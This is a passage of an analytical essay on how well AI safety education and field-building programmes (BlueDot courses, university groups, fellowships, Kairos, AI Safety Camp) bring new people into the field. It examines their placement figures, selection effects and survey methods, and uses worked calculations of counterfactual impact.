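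With more vacancies, more of BlueDot's participants would have found work in AI safety without the course. But most of the advertisements were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were for beginners. The median age of those who filled in the final form in the 2021 round was 24. If the 2022 participants were about as old, many would have struggled to qualify.

The 105 newcomers from this course can also be compared with the growth of the field. If the field grew from 400 people to between 610 and 780, it gained 210 to 380, and the 105 would equal between a quarter and a half of that increase. The comparison is rough, because people also leave the field and BlueDot may have counted independent researchers or students who don't appear on any organisation's staff. But it suggests that the course attracted a large share of the people who were about to enter AI safety, which is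 impressive as recruitment. It also gives reason to doubt that most of the 105 needed the course, since employers were hiring quickly and these were the people most eager to be hired.

Employers might also have filled the same jobs with other people. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the role. Suppose that all 20 of BlueDot's unexpected recruits owed their careers to the course, but that in 15 cases the employer had an equally good second choice. The course would then have added only five people's worth of work. This is less of a problem where employers can't find enough good applicants, or where a recruit starts an organisation or project that wouldn't otherwise exist.

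BlueDot expects its current courses to have more impact than the 2022 one, partly because graduates now have far more opportunities in AI safety. It has also improved the teaching, and now tracks attendance and moves people out of groups that have shrunk. Better teaching could well make the courses more effective, but the extra opportunities are a weaker reason to expect more impact, because they are also open to people who never take a course.

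### Getting there sooner

Even if the 85 would have entered the field anyway, the course may have helped them and the field. Bernardi says newcomers in 2020 were usually told to read everything on a research forum, where beginners couldn't tell important posts from half-finished ideas, or to ask researchers to explain the basics one conversation at a time. A reading list in a sensible order could plausibly save months, even for people who were certain to persist. He also thinks the course helped people who were too shy to approach a researcher.

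In a comment on Thomas-Walters's article, Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that MATS's main goal is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to be "entirely counterfactual" for getting them hired. He expects AGI within a few years, and if he is right, a researcher who starts in 2024 could be much more useful than if they started in 2026.

The Center for AI Safety's discount rate, under which research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, makes it possible to compare speeding people up with adding them. Suppose that the 20 new people each work for ten years, and that the 85 each start a year earlier than they would have done and otherwise have the same careers. Measured in years of work done now, the gains are

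$$20\int_0^{10} 0.8^t\,dt \approx 80 \quad\text{and}\quad 85\int_0^{1} 0.8^t\,dt \approx 76$$

so the two effects are worth about the same. If the course saved the 85 only three months each, the second figure would fall to about 21. At a lower discount rate, adding people would count for more, because the later years of their careers would keep more of their value.

BlueDot reports that alumni said the course helped them find roles sooner, but doesn't say how many alumni said this or how many months they saved. Thomas-Walters accepts that getting the right person into the right role faster is worth money, but points out that claiming a course did this is different from claiming it added someone to the field, and needs different evidence. To support the claim that a course sped people up, an organiser would have to estimate when each person would have started without it.

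A single check in 2024 also can't separate people the course brought into AI safety from people who would have entered later anyway. If the course led two participants to take AI safety jobs by early 2024, they would look the same at that date, even if one would otherwise have entered the field in 2025 and the other never would have. BlueDot claims that most of the 20 wouldn't be working on AI safety "today" without the course, but some of them might have entered later. A check in 2027 or 2028 on similar people who hadn't taken the course would help show how many.

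### Whether anyone can know

Bernardi doubted that organisers could ever settle the question. In March 2024, three months before BlueDot published its estimate, he wrote that people take a course because they are already interested in the topic, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". He noted that most participants in the alignment course had already done some reading on the subject, such as a book or some blog posts, by the time they applied. He suggested measuring something more specific, such as how many participants complete a project that builds towards a career in the field.

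He is right about any one person, but a comparison group would let an organiser estimate the average effect. BlueDot turned away 108 applicants but has published no comparison with them. Counting projects, as Bernardi suggests, would show more clearly what participants did during the course. It wouldn't show whether they would have entered AI safety without the course, because people already heading into the field are also more likely to finish a project.

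### What people planned to do next

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises 61 responses to a separate survey, which asked people linked to the same curriculum about their next steps. The vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course. Many also mentioned further reading, or applying for, starting or finishing a PhD or another degree. Only two said they would seek funding.

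This survey and BlueDot's 36% come from different samples, so comparing them doesn't show that most people failed to carry out their plans. The survey's organisers announced it on LessWrong, and those who saw it and chose to reply may have been more committed than the 342 people with offers. It is also unclear from the summary whether the jobs they were looking for had to be in AI safety. Someone who planned to apply for a software job and then got one would have carried out their plan but would still count as a failure by BlueDot's measure.

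The low number seeking funding is a little surprising, because grants for independent research were another way into the field. Perhaps people who had just finished an introductory course didn't feel ready to propose their own project, or would have applied later. People's answers about their next steps are weak evidence of where they will be in two years.

BlueDot is in a better position to compare plans with career moves because it has data on both for the same people. Of the 342, 324 weren't working on AI safety at the start, and about 105 of those later were. BlueDot hasn't published how many of the 324 had said on their forms that they wanted to work on it. If 200 had, then 85 of the 200 (43%) later did, compared with 20 of the other 124 (16%), and a stated plan would be a useful guide to what people later did. If 280 had, the shares would be 85 of 280 (30%) and 20 of 44 (45%), so people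 who said they wanted to work on AI safety would have been less likely to end up doing so than those who didn't. That would be a strange result, but nothing BlueDot has published rules it out.

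## Who gets in and who finishes: BlueDot's 2024 admissions data and later placement claims

BlueDot has published little about how it chose the 342 people it offered places in 2022, but much more about the round of the alignment course that began in March 2024. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot's Jones (2024) reviewed who applied, who got in and how they did, mainly so that he and a colleague could recruit better participants next time. His figures show how much selection had shaped the group before the first session, though he wasn't trying to measure the course's effect.

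### Where the participants came from

About 51% of applicants, and 60% of the people BlueDot accepted, had heard of the course through a recommendation. Of those accepted, 20% came through the effective altruism community, 15% through 80,000 Hours and 5% through a handful of other AI safety programmes and video makers. Jones labels the remaining 20% "generic referrals". These shares imply that applicants with a recommendation were about 1.4 times as likely to get in as the others:

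$$\frac{0.60/0.51}{0.40/0.49} \approx 1.44$$

BlueDot staff judged applicants mostly by their answers to three open questions on the application form. They didn't score people on where they had heard about the course, but applicants from some sources gave much better answers.

| Source | Accepted | Dropped out | High-quality project | Missed at most one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | – | 30% | – |
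| 80,000 Hours | 58% | – | 16% | – |
| Web search | – | 7% | – | – |
| Rational Animations (a YouTube channel) | 15% | 9% | "some" | 45% |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Everyone | – | 17% | 12–14% | 30% |

(A dash means that Jones gives no figure.)

Jones suggests that people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they already shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had considered how they might contribute. Such people are also more likely to enter the field without a course, so BlueDot's admissions favoured applicants who were already more likely to reach the outcome it hopes to produce.

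The LinkedIn figures are the most striking in the table and the least reliable. Jones warns that BlueDot accepted few people from the adverts. A group of three, with one dropping out and one attending almost everything, would produce both 33% figures. The Rational Animations viewers are better evidence that a low acceptance rate needn't mean weak participants, since those who got in attended more regularly than average.

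The categories are also rough, because applicants described in their own words where they had heard about the course. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, asked 125 people who had written only "LinkedIn" to be more specific. Of the 51 who replied, 15 had seen an advert, 32 had come through LinkedIn another way and four couldn't remember. He concluded that adverts accounted for "at least 32%" of the group, which is 15 of the 47 who remembered. But the confirmed minimum is 15 of 125, or 12%, because the 74 people who didn't reply may all have come through something other than an advert.

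### Who kept coming

Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and undergraduates 5.9. Among those who came at least once, the averages were 8.5 and 7.6, so about 11% of the professionals and 22% of the undergraduates never attended. The few high-school students BlueDot admitted came to only 4.5 sessions on average, even though staff had tried to select for commitment.

Jones thinks that professionals have more regular schedules, and that those who sign up for an online course may be more serious than the average undergraduate. Whatever the reason, professionals make up a larger share of graduates than of everyone accepted. They can also start a full-time job sooner than a second-year student, so counting only graduates probably raises a programme's placement rate.

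Participants with good attendance didn't always do good work. PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), while postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%), perhaps because they had less free time.

### How well the ratings predicted results

Staff gave each application one of five ratings, from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted applicants with either kind of yes and some rated "neutral". Jones then compared the "strong yes" participants with the rest.

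| | "Strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator highlighted them as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' opinions was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it is fairly weak evidence because it was one of three comparisons. Facilitators may also have liked the same qualities as the admissions staff, such as enthusiasm and a clear career plan, even if those qualities don't make anyone a better researcher.

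Jones suspects two tendencies cancelled out. The best applicants were keener to learn but also busier, and some in senior roles saw no point in doing a project similar to work they already did in their jobs.

The ratings may have been more useful than the table implies, because the table covers only people who got in. BlueDot had already rejected the weakest applicants, so we can't see how they would have done. Staff had also reviewed the "neutral" applicants again before accepting some of them, which would make the two groups more alike.

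Another of Jones's results overstates how well the ratings predicted performance. He defined a "strong participant" as anyone who was rated "strong yes", submitted a high-quality project or impressed their facilitator. Among strong participants, 20% had been rated "neutral", compared with 25% of everyone on the course. He took this as a sign of some predictive power. But the definition is partly circular, because everyone rated "strong yes" counts as strong even if they never attend.

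Suppose that 100 participants consist of 10 rated "strong yes", 65 "weak yes" and 25 "neutral". Suppose also that the ratings predict nothing, so that 15% of each group does a good project or impresses a facilitator. The neutral share of strong participants is then

$$\frac{0.15 \times 25}{10 + 0.15 \times 90} \approx 16\%$$

This is already well below 25%, and lower than the 20% that Jones found. BlueDot hasn't published how many people received each rating, but if even 4% got a "strong yes", the definition alone could explain the drop from 25% to 20%.

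The same problem affects his finding that strong participants write well. Staff rated people on written answers, and the judges marked projects partly on clear communication, as Jones acknowledges. He calls his measures "highly lossy proxies for impact" and gives examples of people they missed, including a participant in national security who couldn't share their project.

### The applicants BlueDot turned down

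Jones also looked up a few of the people BlueDot had rejected. They seemed to have had strong skills when they applied, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested they were now seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded. He concluded BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

The check also matters for measuring the course's effect. BlueDot could have counted these people among its successes if they had taken the course, yet they were making progress without it. Jones published his review only about four months after the course began, so anyone who had found a job by then was probably already close to finding one when they applied.

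An informal check like this can show that some rejected applicants enter the field, but not how many. Jones doesn't say how many profiles he looked at, how he chose them or how many showed no interest in AI safety. If he picked people whose names he recognised, for instance, he would have been more likely to find successes.

A full comparison of admitted and rejected applicants would have been fairly easy. The number of facilitators usually limited the number of places, so some applicants near the cutoff probably missed out for reasons unrelated to their ability. But they could still get much of the teaching elsewhere. In its impact report for 2023, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula. If rejected applicants joined these groups, the comparison would show the benefit of a place at BlueDot over the next best option, which is smaller than the benefit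 of the course over nothing.

### What BlueDot measured instead

The next round ran from June to October 2024. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, wrote that BlueDot would ideally measure whether more people were having a positive impact, but that measuring this directly was "very difficult". BlueDot would have to know both what its graduates had achieved and how much BlueDot had contributed. Measuring this would also take a long time, because people often need more training before they can do much for the field.

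He used other measures, including attendance, ratings of the reading material and the number and quality of projects. Half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March, and judges rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, up from 42%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all participants with a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%. (The 15% is slightly higher than the earlier review implies, perhaps because some people submitted late.)

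Part of the improvement may have come from better teaching. BlueDot kept groups together for the project phase and gave people templates for proposals and write-ups. But it had also changed its application form partway through the March round, and it recruited judges for June through a public job advert rather than through its own contacts, as before. Different participants or more generous judges could also have raised the figures.

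Jones also thought the course did an "okay, but not excellent" job of motivating people, and that participants often failed to grasp how serious an AI catastrophe could be. Some facilitators agreed that the course was unclear about this. These impressions came from interviews, facilitators and project work. Without a before-and-after survey of risk estimates, we can't tell whether participants became more or less worried.

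The 2023 impact report contains even less about outcomes. BlueDot counted more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022 and 100 participants in a pilot course on biosecurity. It described its new software and printed testimonials, but gave no figures on graduates' careers. In its *Case for Support* three months later, BlueDot asked donors for $5 million. Its main evidence of impact was still the 2022 cohort, and it now described all 123 people as having "impactful AI safety roles".

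### A quarter of graduates within six months

By March 2026, BlueDot Impact was claiming on its home page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months. The claim was still there in November.

BlueDot hasn't published a definition of an impactful role, the number of graduates behind the percentage or its method for tracing them. BlueDot's website index lists courses, policies and a blog, but no page on outcomes. Its 2026 blog posts include interviews with people who changed careers, but no title suggests a report on how many graduates did so.

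The missing details could change the figure a great deal. BlueDot might count fellowships, part-time work or jobs in biosecurity. It might also count people who had an impactful role before they enrolled and then moved to another. *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot's page on its funding for career changers, describes support for working full-time on AI safety, including time spent learning and exploring options. If receiving such a grant counts as landing a role, BlueDot can raise its placement rate by giving out more grants.

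The 25% figure covers only graduates. If 17% of participants drop out, as in March 2024, and none of them finds an impactful role, the rate among those who started is about 21%. People also often take an introductory course and then a specialised one, so if BlueDot counts course completions, one new job could appear in the total twice.

BlueDot's other figures suggest that the 25% can't be the share of all its alumni who work full-time on AI safety. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, but its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a course page from November 2026, mentions only "100s" of alumni doing such work, which would be less than 10% of the total. Yet BlueDot Impact's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, a job advert from July 2025, puts the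 number of graduates in "high-impact jobs" at around 1,000.

These figures could all be true if BlueDot defines the roles differently each time or if the 25% comes from a few recent, unusually successful cohorts, but a reader can't tell which explanation applies.

### Choosing people who are about to act

Even if the 25% were carefully measured, it would be hard to credit to the courses, because BlueDot now selects applicants for something very close to the outcome. *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (BlueDot Impact, April 2026) says that BlueDot rejects more than half of applications and wants people who are "already taking action", for example by applying for roles. It also advises applicants to ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months, the same period over which BlueDot counts placements.

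If half of a class of 100 are already applying for jobs when they enrol, and 40% of those applicants would find one within six months without the course, then 20 people would get jobs regardless. BlueDot could therefore report a placement rate of 25% after helping only five people.

It is reasonable for BlueDot to prefer such applicants. It looks for promising participants during its courses and introduces them to hiring managers, which probably helps some of them more than the reading does. Someone who is ready to move may benefit most from an introduction. But staff presumably choose people they expect employers to like, so the participants who receive the most help would also have the best chances without it.

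Employers seem to value the courses. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which draws on answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations, lists BlueDot first among the programmes that several of them recommended for building skills. 80,000 Hours is not neutral, since it refers many of BlueDot's applicants. Employers may also recommend a course without knowing whether its graduates would have been hired anyway.

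### From 342 people to 12,000

Comparing the 25% with the 2022 cohort's 36% doesn't show whether the courses have become more or less effective, because the earlier figure covered everyone with an offer and a two-year period.

The participants also seem to have changed. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page for its main introductory course, mentions teachers, lawyers and community organisers in recent groups. BlueDot also says there that it has trained 12,000 people. If 36% of them worked full-time on AI safety, that would be about 4,300 people, more than Erwan's estimate for the entire field, so the 2022 rate can't have held as BlueDot grew.

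A lower placement rate wouldn't necessarily mean the courses had become less useful. Suppose 36 people from an early class of 100 entered the field, but 30 of them would have done so anyway. A later class of the same size attracts more newcomers, and only 15 enter the field, five of whom would have done so anyway. The placement rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of people who entered the field because of the course has risen from six to ten. BlueDot could also raise the rate again by admitting only people who were already looking for jobs, but it might then add fewer people to the field than before.

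## Student groups and what their former members credit

BlueDot has paid staff who can look up hundreds of former participants, but most student groups depend on volunteers who have classes and will soon graduate. These groups publish how many people applied and how many kept coming, but rarely what participants did afterward. Much of the evidence for student groups therefore comes from people who already work in AI safety and remember a group as one of the things that brought them into the field.

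### Harvard and MIT in 2022

In early autumn 2022, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read papers on AI alignment. Three months later there were two large organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team (now AISST) and MIT AI Alignment. In a joint update that winter, the two groups reported that more than 230 people had applied to their introductory fellowship. They enrolled about 130 in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 (46%) were still attending at the time of the update.

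The organisers at Harvard and MIT worked hard to keep people. More than a dozen of them each put in over ten hours a week, and all but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic. Participants ate and did the reading during the meetings, so nobody could fall behind by skipping homework. Technical fellows still dropped out about as often as those at Georgia Tech. At both places, policy fellows were more likely to stay, and at Harvard and MIT 14 of 15 kept coming.

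Attrition was higher at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers weren't sure why, but suspected the later start, the lack of an office and fewer friends joining together. These are ordinary reasons for leaving a club, which suggests that many of those who left hadn't reached any conclusion about AI risk.

The organisers concluded that students come for the technical puzzles. They advertised alignment as an interesting problem that also happens to be important, rather than as a way to do good. Many fellows' favourite topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The course didn't reach it until weeks seven and eight, after many people had left, so the organisers planned to move it earlier. But the fellows who praised interpretability had stayed at least seven weeks, and those who left in week three might have liked it less.

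Students who enjoy the puzzles may also remain unconvinced of the danger. In a comment on the update, an organiser at the University of Southern California wrote that "a good chunk" of members there still didn't accept that AGI threatens human survival this century. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has since drawn nearly the opposite lesson from its own fellowships, and is replacing some of the technical detail with material on why AI safety matters. Both groups are relying on impressions. The Harvard and MIT organisers sometimes gave sections different readings to see which worked better, and the same method could be used to compare the two approaches.

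The update doesn't report how many fellows became more deeply involved. Two retreats drew 85 people, including guests from AI companies, and "multiple participants" at each said they were now significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. A few months later, Nyandoro reported in the student newspaper (*Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*) that the Harvard team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT. Even if all 35 had done the autumn fellowship, they would be only 27% of the 130 who enrolled, and some had probably belonged to the original club.

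### A small shift in Vancouver

Only one student group, at the University of British Columbia, appears to have published a before-and-after survey of career plans. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes the group's first year, 2024–25. In the first term, the group accepted 32 of 58 applicants to a technical introduction, which met for two hours a week over dinner. At the first and last sessions, participants anonymously rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

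The average rose from 3.41 (22 answers) to 3.69 (16 answers), and the median was 3.5 both times. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can match them, and attrition alone could explain the rise. The averages imply totals of 75 points at the start and 59 at the end. Suppose that the 16 people at the last session had all answered at the first one, and that none of them had changed their minds. The six who were missing at the end would then have started with an average of

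$$\frac{75 - 59}{6} \approx 2.7$$

which is slightly on the "disagree" side of neutral. Students who don't want a career in AI safety are the ones most likely to stop coming to a course about it, so this is quite plausible.

Josh had hoped for more, because he thought students gave their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk might redirect many of them. He believed AI had at least a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade, and was confused that participants didn't seem to react as he had. He suggests this may have been because jobs in the field looked out of reach, the arguments can take months or years to sink in, and few people reorganise their lives around an idea. The founders had also defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias and deepfakes, and most of the members they attracted cared mainly about present-day harms.

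Even so, Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group influenced at least some of them. About 50 people took part in its programmes that year, and if all seven were among them, that would be 14%. Such a count is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much the group contributed. One recruit, whom Lucy met at a dance class, already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into both MATS and a fellowship at Anthropic.

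The survey had no question about how likely participants thought a catastrophe was, and Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the second term. No student group appears to have published risk estimates from before and after a fellowship.

Georgia Tech's group did better on placements in 2025–26, which its organisers call an outlier year. More than 15 members went into paid fellowships or full-time jobs. The group admitted roughly 170 people that year, but these figures don't give a placement rate because some of those who found positions had joined earlier. One of them was Parv, an organiser from the year before, who became chief of staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The organisers advise other groups to spot exceptional people early and spend most of their time on them. This may well be the best use of volunteers' time, but, as with BlueDot's introductions to employers, the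 help goes to those who already had the best prospects. Georgia Tech's intensive technical training, which was open to less exceptional members, did badly. About 40 people joined, and only two still work with the group.

### Three paid summer fellowships

In the summer of 2022, three fellowships based at Stanford, in Switzerland and at Cambridge jointly surveyed their participants. The fellowships were research programmes of eight to ten weeks that paid fellows roughly $6,000 to $7,500, gave them mentors, and covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. Although they were not introductory reading groups, they are a useful comparison because the survey tracked career plans over a whole summer.

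Of the 78 fellows in the three programmes, 68 filled in at least one of the three survey rounds and 50 (64%) filled in the last. Organisers could link first and final answers for only 25 fellows (32%).

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years of their lives in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was already about 80% when they arrived and did not measurably increase, probably in part because it had little room to rise. Cambridge received about 650 applications for 24 places and Stanford about 325 for 33, so both could choose people who were already committed.

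The Swiss programme had only about 80 applicants and deliberately accepted some who knew less about the subject. Its fellows began less sure of their careers and changed their plans more, in both directions. Four became much less likely to work on existential risk, while another had the largest increase in the survey. A programme that aims to change career plans needs to admit people who are still open to changing them, and should expect some to turn away from the field.

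In the survey, fellows also said what they would have done if they had been turned down. The most common answers were an internship in another field, studying or doing research alone, and nothing related to a career. Few would have spent the summer in a similar programme, so the fellowships changed what people did for those two months. But people who put their chances of a career in the field at 80% would probably have looked for another way into it afterwards.

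The survey's designers acknowledged several flaws. To link answers anonymously, they asked fellows to make up a code from personal details, but two pairs of fellows made up the same code, so the designers discarded four sets of answers. They asked fellows which programme they belonged to only in the last round, so they couldn't match anyone who skipped that round to a programme. They asked about specific career options at the start but forgot to ask again at the end. They also regretted labelling the lowest score for a mentor "not very useful", because some fellows may not have read it as the worst possible rating.

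### Asking people who are already in the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, asked people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, what had led them toward that work.

The respondents were not a random sample in either year. Open Philanthropy describes the 2020 group as a subset of people doing, or interested in, work it considered a priority for humanity's long-term future. Eli Rose, who ran that survey, wanted up-to-date information on what was working, so he focused on people whose influences, if any, were probably fairly recent.

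Asya Bergal reports the survey's 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), where she argues for putting more people and money into such programmes. She works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds many of them, so she is partly assessing her own team's grants. The survey asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, and they could write anything, including "my partner". Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

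| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run such programmes. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. With 329 answers, chance would move the 25% by only about five points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from who was surveyed, and a larger survey that recruited the same way would have the same problem.

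The 25% also isn't specific to AI safety fellowships, because "university group" includes effective altruism groups. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism.

AGI Safety Fundamentals received only five mentions in the survey, although 123 people from BlueDot's 2022 course were working on AI safety by 2024. Some of the 123 had probably not entered the field when the survey took place, and people who used the curriculum on campus might have credited their university group instead. Or graduates may not consider the course one of the four things that mattered most.

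### What a survey of professionals leaves out

Even a perfect sample of professionals would leave two questions open: how likely a student who joins a group is to enter the field, and how many people the groups added to it. Suppose that there are 1,000 AI safety professionals and that 600 of them, or 60%, once belonged to a student group. (Coefficient Giving's 60% is a different figure, because it covers everything the team funded.)

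A member's chance of becoming a professional depends on how many members there were in total:

$$\Pr(\text{professional} \mid \text{member}) = \frac{600}{\text{number of members}}$$

What the groups added depends on something else again, which is how many of the 600 would have entered the field without them.

| Total members | Of the 600, would have entered anyway | Chance that a member becomes a professional | People the groups added |
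|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 540 | 20% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 20% | 540 |
| 30,000 | 540 | 2% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 2% | 540 |

A survey of the 1,000 professionals would find the same 60% in all four cases.

In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimate that more than 90% of the organisers and engaged members of Georgia Tech's group in 2024–25 had done its introductory fellowship. Yet fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members. Someone who interviewed only the engaged members would conclude that the fellowship was almost essential, and would miss most of the people who had done it. Neither figure measures the fellowship's effect.

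Surveys of professionals also miss anyone a group put off. If a student who might have become a researcher finds the members smug or the arguments weak and goes into finance instead, she won't be in the sample. Bergal accepts that programmes of this kind can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, though she thinks the good they have done clearly outweighs the harm.

### How much many similar stories prove

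Bergal doesn't directly answer the objection that her team sampled only people in or near the field. Her closest reply is that the evidence comes from many people, in surveys and in separate conversations. A large share of people credited the same few kinds of programme, even though they could have credited anything. This suggests that careers can be influenced on purpose and aren't just the result of many accidents.

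These accounts are real evidence, because few people would have put irrelevant programmes in their top four, ahead of teachers, friends and books. But additional accounts make a conclusion more reliable only to the extent that they can be wrong in different ways. These respondents moved in overlapping circles, where it is normal to explain one's career by naming a student group or a retreat, and the same funder asked them all the question. If they all tend to give programmes too much credit, having 300 accounts doesn't correct the error.

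Bergal also collected nine longer accounts, which she says she partly cherry-picked. Three came from people who had been involved with AI safety at Harvard. Adam Kaufman, now at the research non-profit Redwood Research, calls the Harvard team "probably fairly counterfactual for me". Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, says members pushed him to apply for things and made sure he didn't get lost along the way. Max Nadeau, now at Coefficient Giving, had only a vague idea of working on AI safety until he met people at Harvard who were already doing it.

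These accounts suggest that the group helped, but all three men had some interest beforehand, so none is an example of a group persuading someone who had never considered the danger. Nadeau had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime. Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, though he expected it to be far off. Wu had received a book on existential risk as a new student.

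Their stories also involve several programmes. Kaufman credits the Harvard team, a conversation at one of its retreats and an internship he got through MATS. If each counted him as a success, his career would be counted three times. For the same reason, adding the shares in Coefficient Giving's table wouldn't show how much of the field its grants produced.

Some people say they were sped up rather than converted. Catherine Brewer, who also works at Coefficient Giving, thinks that friends from Oxford's effective altruism group got her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have gone into AI governance "regardless", but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. A count of top-four influences does not distinguish either of them from someone whose career a programme changed completely.

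The funder could learn more by putting the same question to people who did not enter the field. Epidemiologists do this in a case-control study, in which they compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Suppose that 60% of AI safety professionals had belonged to a student group, compared with 20% of machine learning graduates of the same age and from the same universities who work on something else. The odds ratio is

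$$\frac{0.60/0.40}{0.20/0.80} = 6$$

so members had six times the odds of ending up in the field, however many members there were in total. Part of that would still be self-selection. But if 55% of the other graduates had also belonged to a group, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the 60% would no longer look impressive.

### The 80 people Kairos found

Kairos started with its own former participants and worked forwards. It has had a larger role in student groups since July 2025, when Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Kairos would take over Open Philanthropy's funding for organisers of university AI safety groups.

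Kairos calls its count of around 80 people in full-time roles a conservative estimate because it included only organisations it considers committed to AI safety. Kairos published the count in the same post as its $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving, but doesn't say the funder based its decision on that count.

Tracing people forwards avoids the main problem with surveying professionals, since the search can include participants who never entered the field. But Kairos hasn't said how many people it searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a rate. The figure also isn't a result for introductory fellowships, because Kairos mostly trains people who run student groups or want to do research, and both are further along than a student at a first reading group.

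Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their careers mainly to its programmes. It points out that many had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and it mentions before-and-after surveys but gives no results. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because someone who got a job after one programme didn't need a second, and might have joined a different one if Kairos had turned them down.

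Events outside the programmes also seem to matter a great deal. Kairos used to think that its most promising participants took one to three years to start doing useful work, but now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency about AI, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If so, some of them might have made the same move without Kairos.

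Kairos is now testing Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information about participants and job applicants who consent. It is meant mainly for recruitment, but Kairos hopes it could also help track what programmes achieve. If it recorded every participant, not only those employers wanted to hear about, it could supply the total missing from the count of 80.

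## Two research programmes with fuller follow-up: AI Safety Camp and MATS

AI Safety Camp and MATS are for people past the introductory stage. Participants spend weeks or months on a research project, and most are already interested in AI safety when they arrive. But many graduates of introductory courses apply to these programmes next, and there is better evidence about what participants did afterwards. That evidence includes estimates of how many would have done the same without the programme, made either by asking participants or by having an outsider judge from public records.

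### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into teams that work on a research project for a few weeks and then write it up. Its organisers paid $10,000 for an impact assessment, which Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published in January 2024. Holton did the investigation. Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, and they and the organisers could comment before publication. The assessment discloses this and also names Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces.

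Holton first surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The share of all participants who owed their start to the camp could be anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 92%, if all of them did, so the survey is very weak evidence about the camp as a whole.

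To get around this, the assessors looked up 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, all of which ran online. They counted someone as a possible new researcher if they had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it. The camp project and follow-up work on it didn't count. Twenty-one people (21%) qualified. The assessors then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had "plausibly changed their career trajectory".

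Removing experienced people makes the estimate more cautious, but experience is a poor guide to who needed the camp. The estimate would still count an undergraduate who had planned for years to work on AI safety but hadn't yet published anything, and would exclude a machine learning researcher who had never thought about safety until the camp. Counting publications also misses people who went into policy or set up organisations, and could have included AI papers unrelated to safety.

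Holton put the share of participants who become researchers because of the camp at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Eight out of 101 is a small number, and chance alone would produce a 70% interval of about

$$0.079 \pm 1.04\sqrt{\frac{0.079 \times 0.921}{101}} \approx 5\% \text{ to } 11\%$$

The published range is therefore about as wide as it would be if all eight owed their careers to the camp and the only uncertainty were chance in who attended. It barely accounts for the possibility that some of them would have entered the field anyway.

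Holton and Yagudin raise that possibility, warning that the camp "draws from people already interested" in AI safety, so someone who seems to have started suddenly may not have needed the camp. If any of the eight would have started publishing anyway, the rate falls by about one percentage point for each. But Holton had expected to find hardly any real changes of direction, and was surprised by how many participants seemed to owe their position to the camp.

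### The cost of a new researcher

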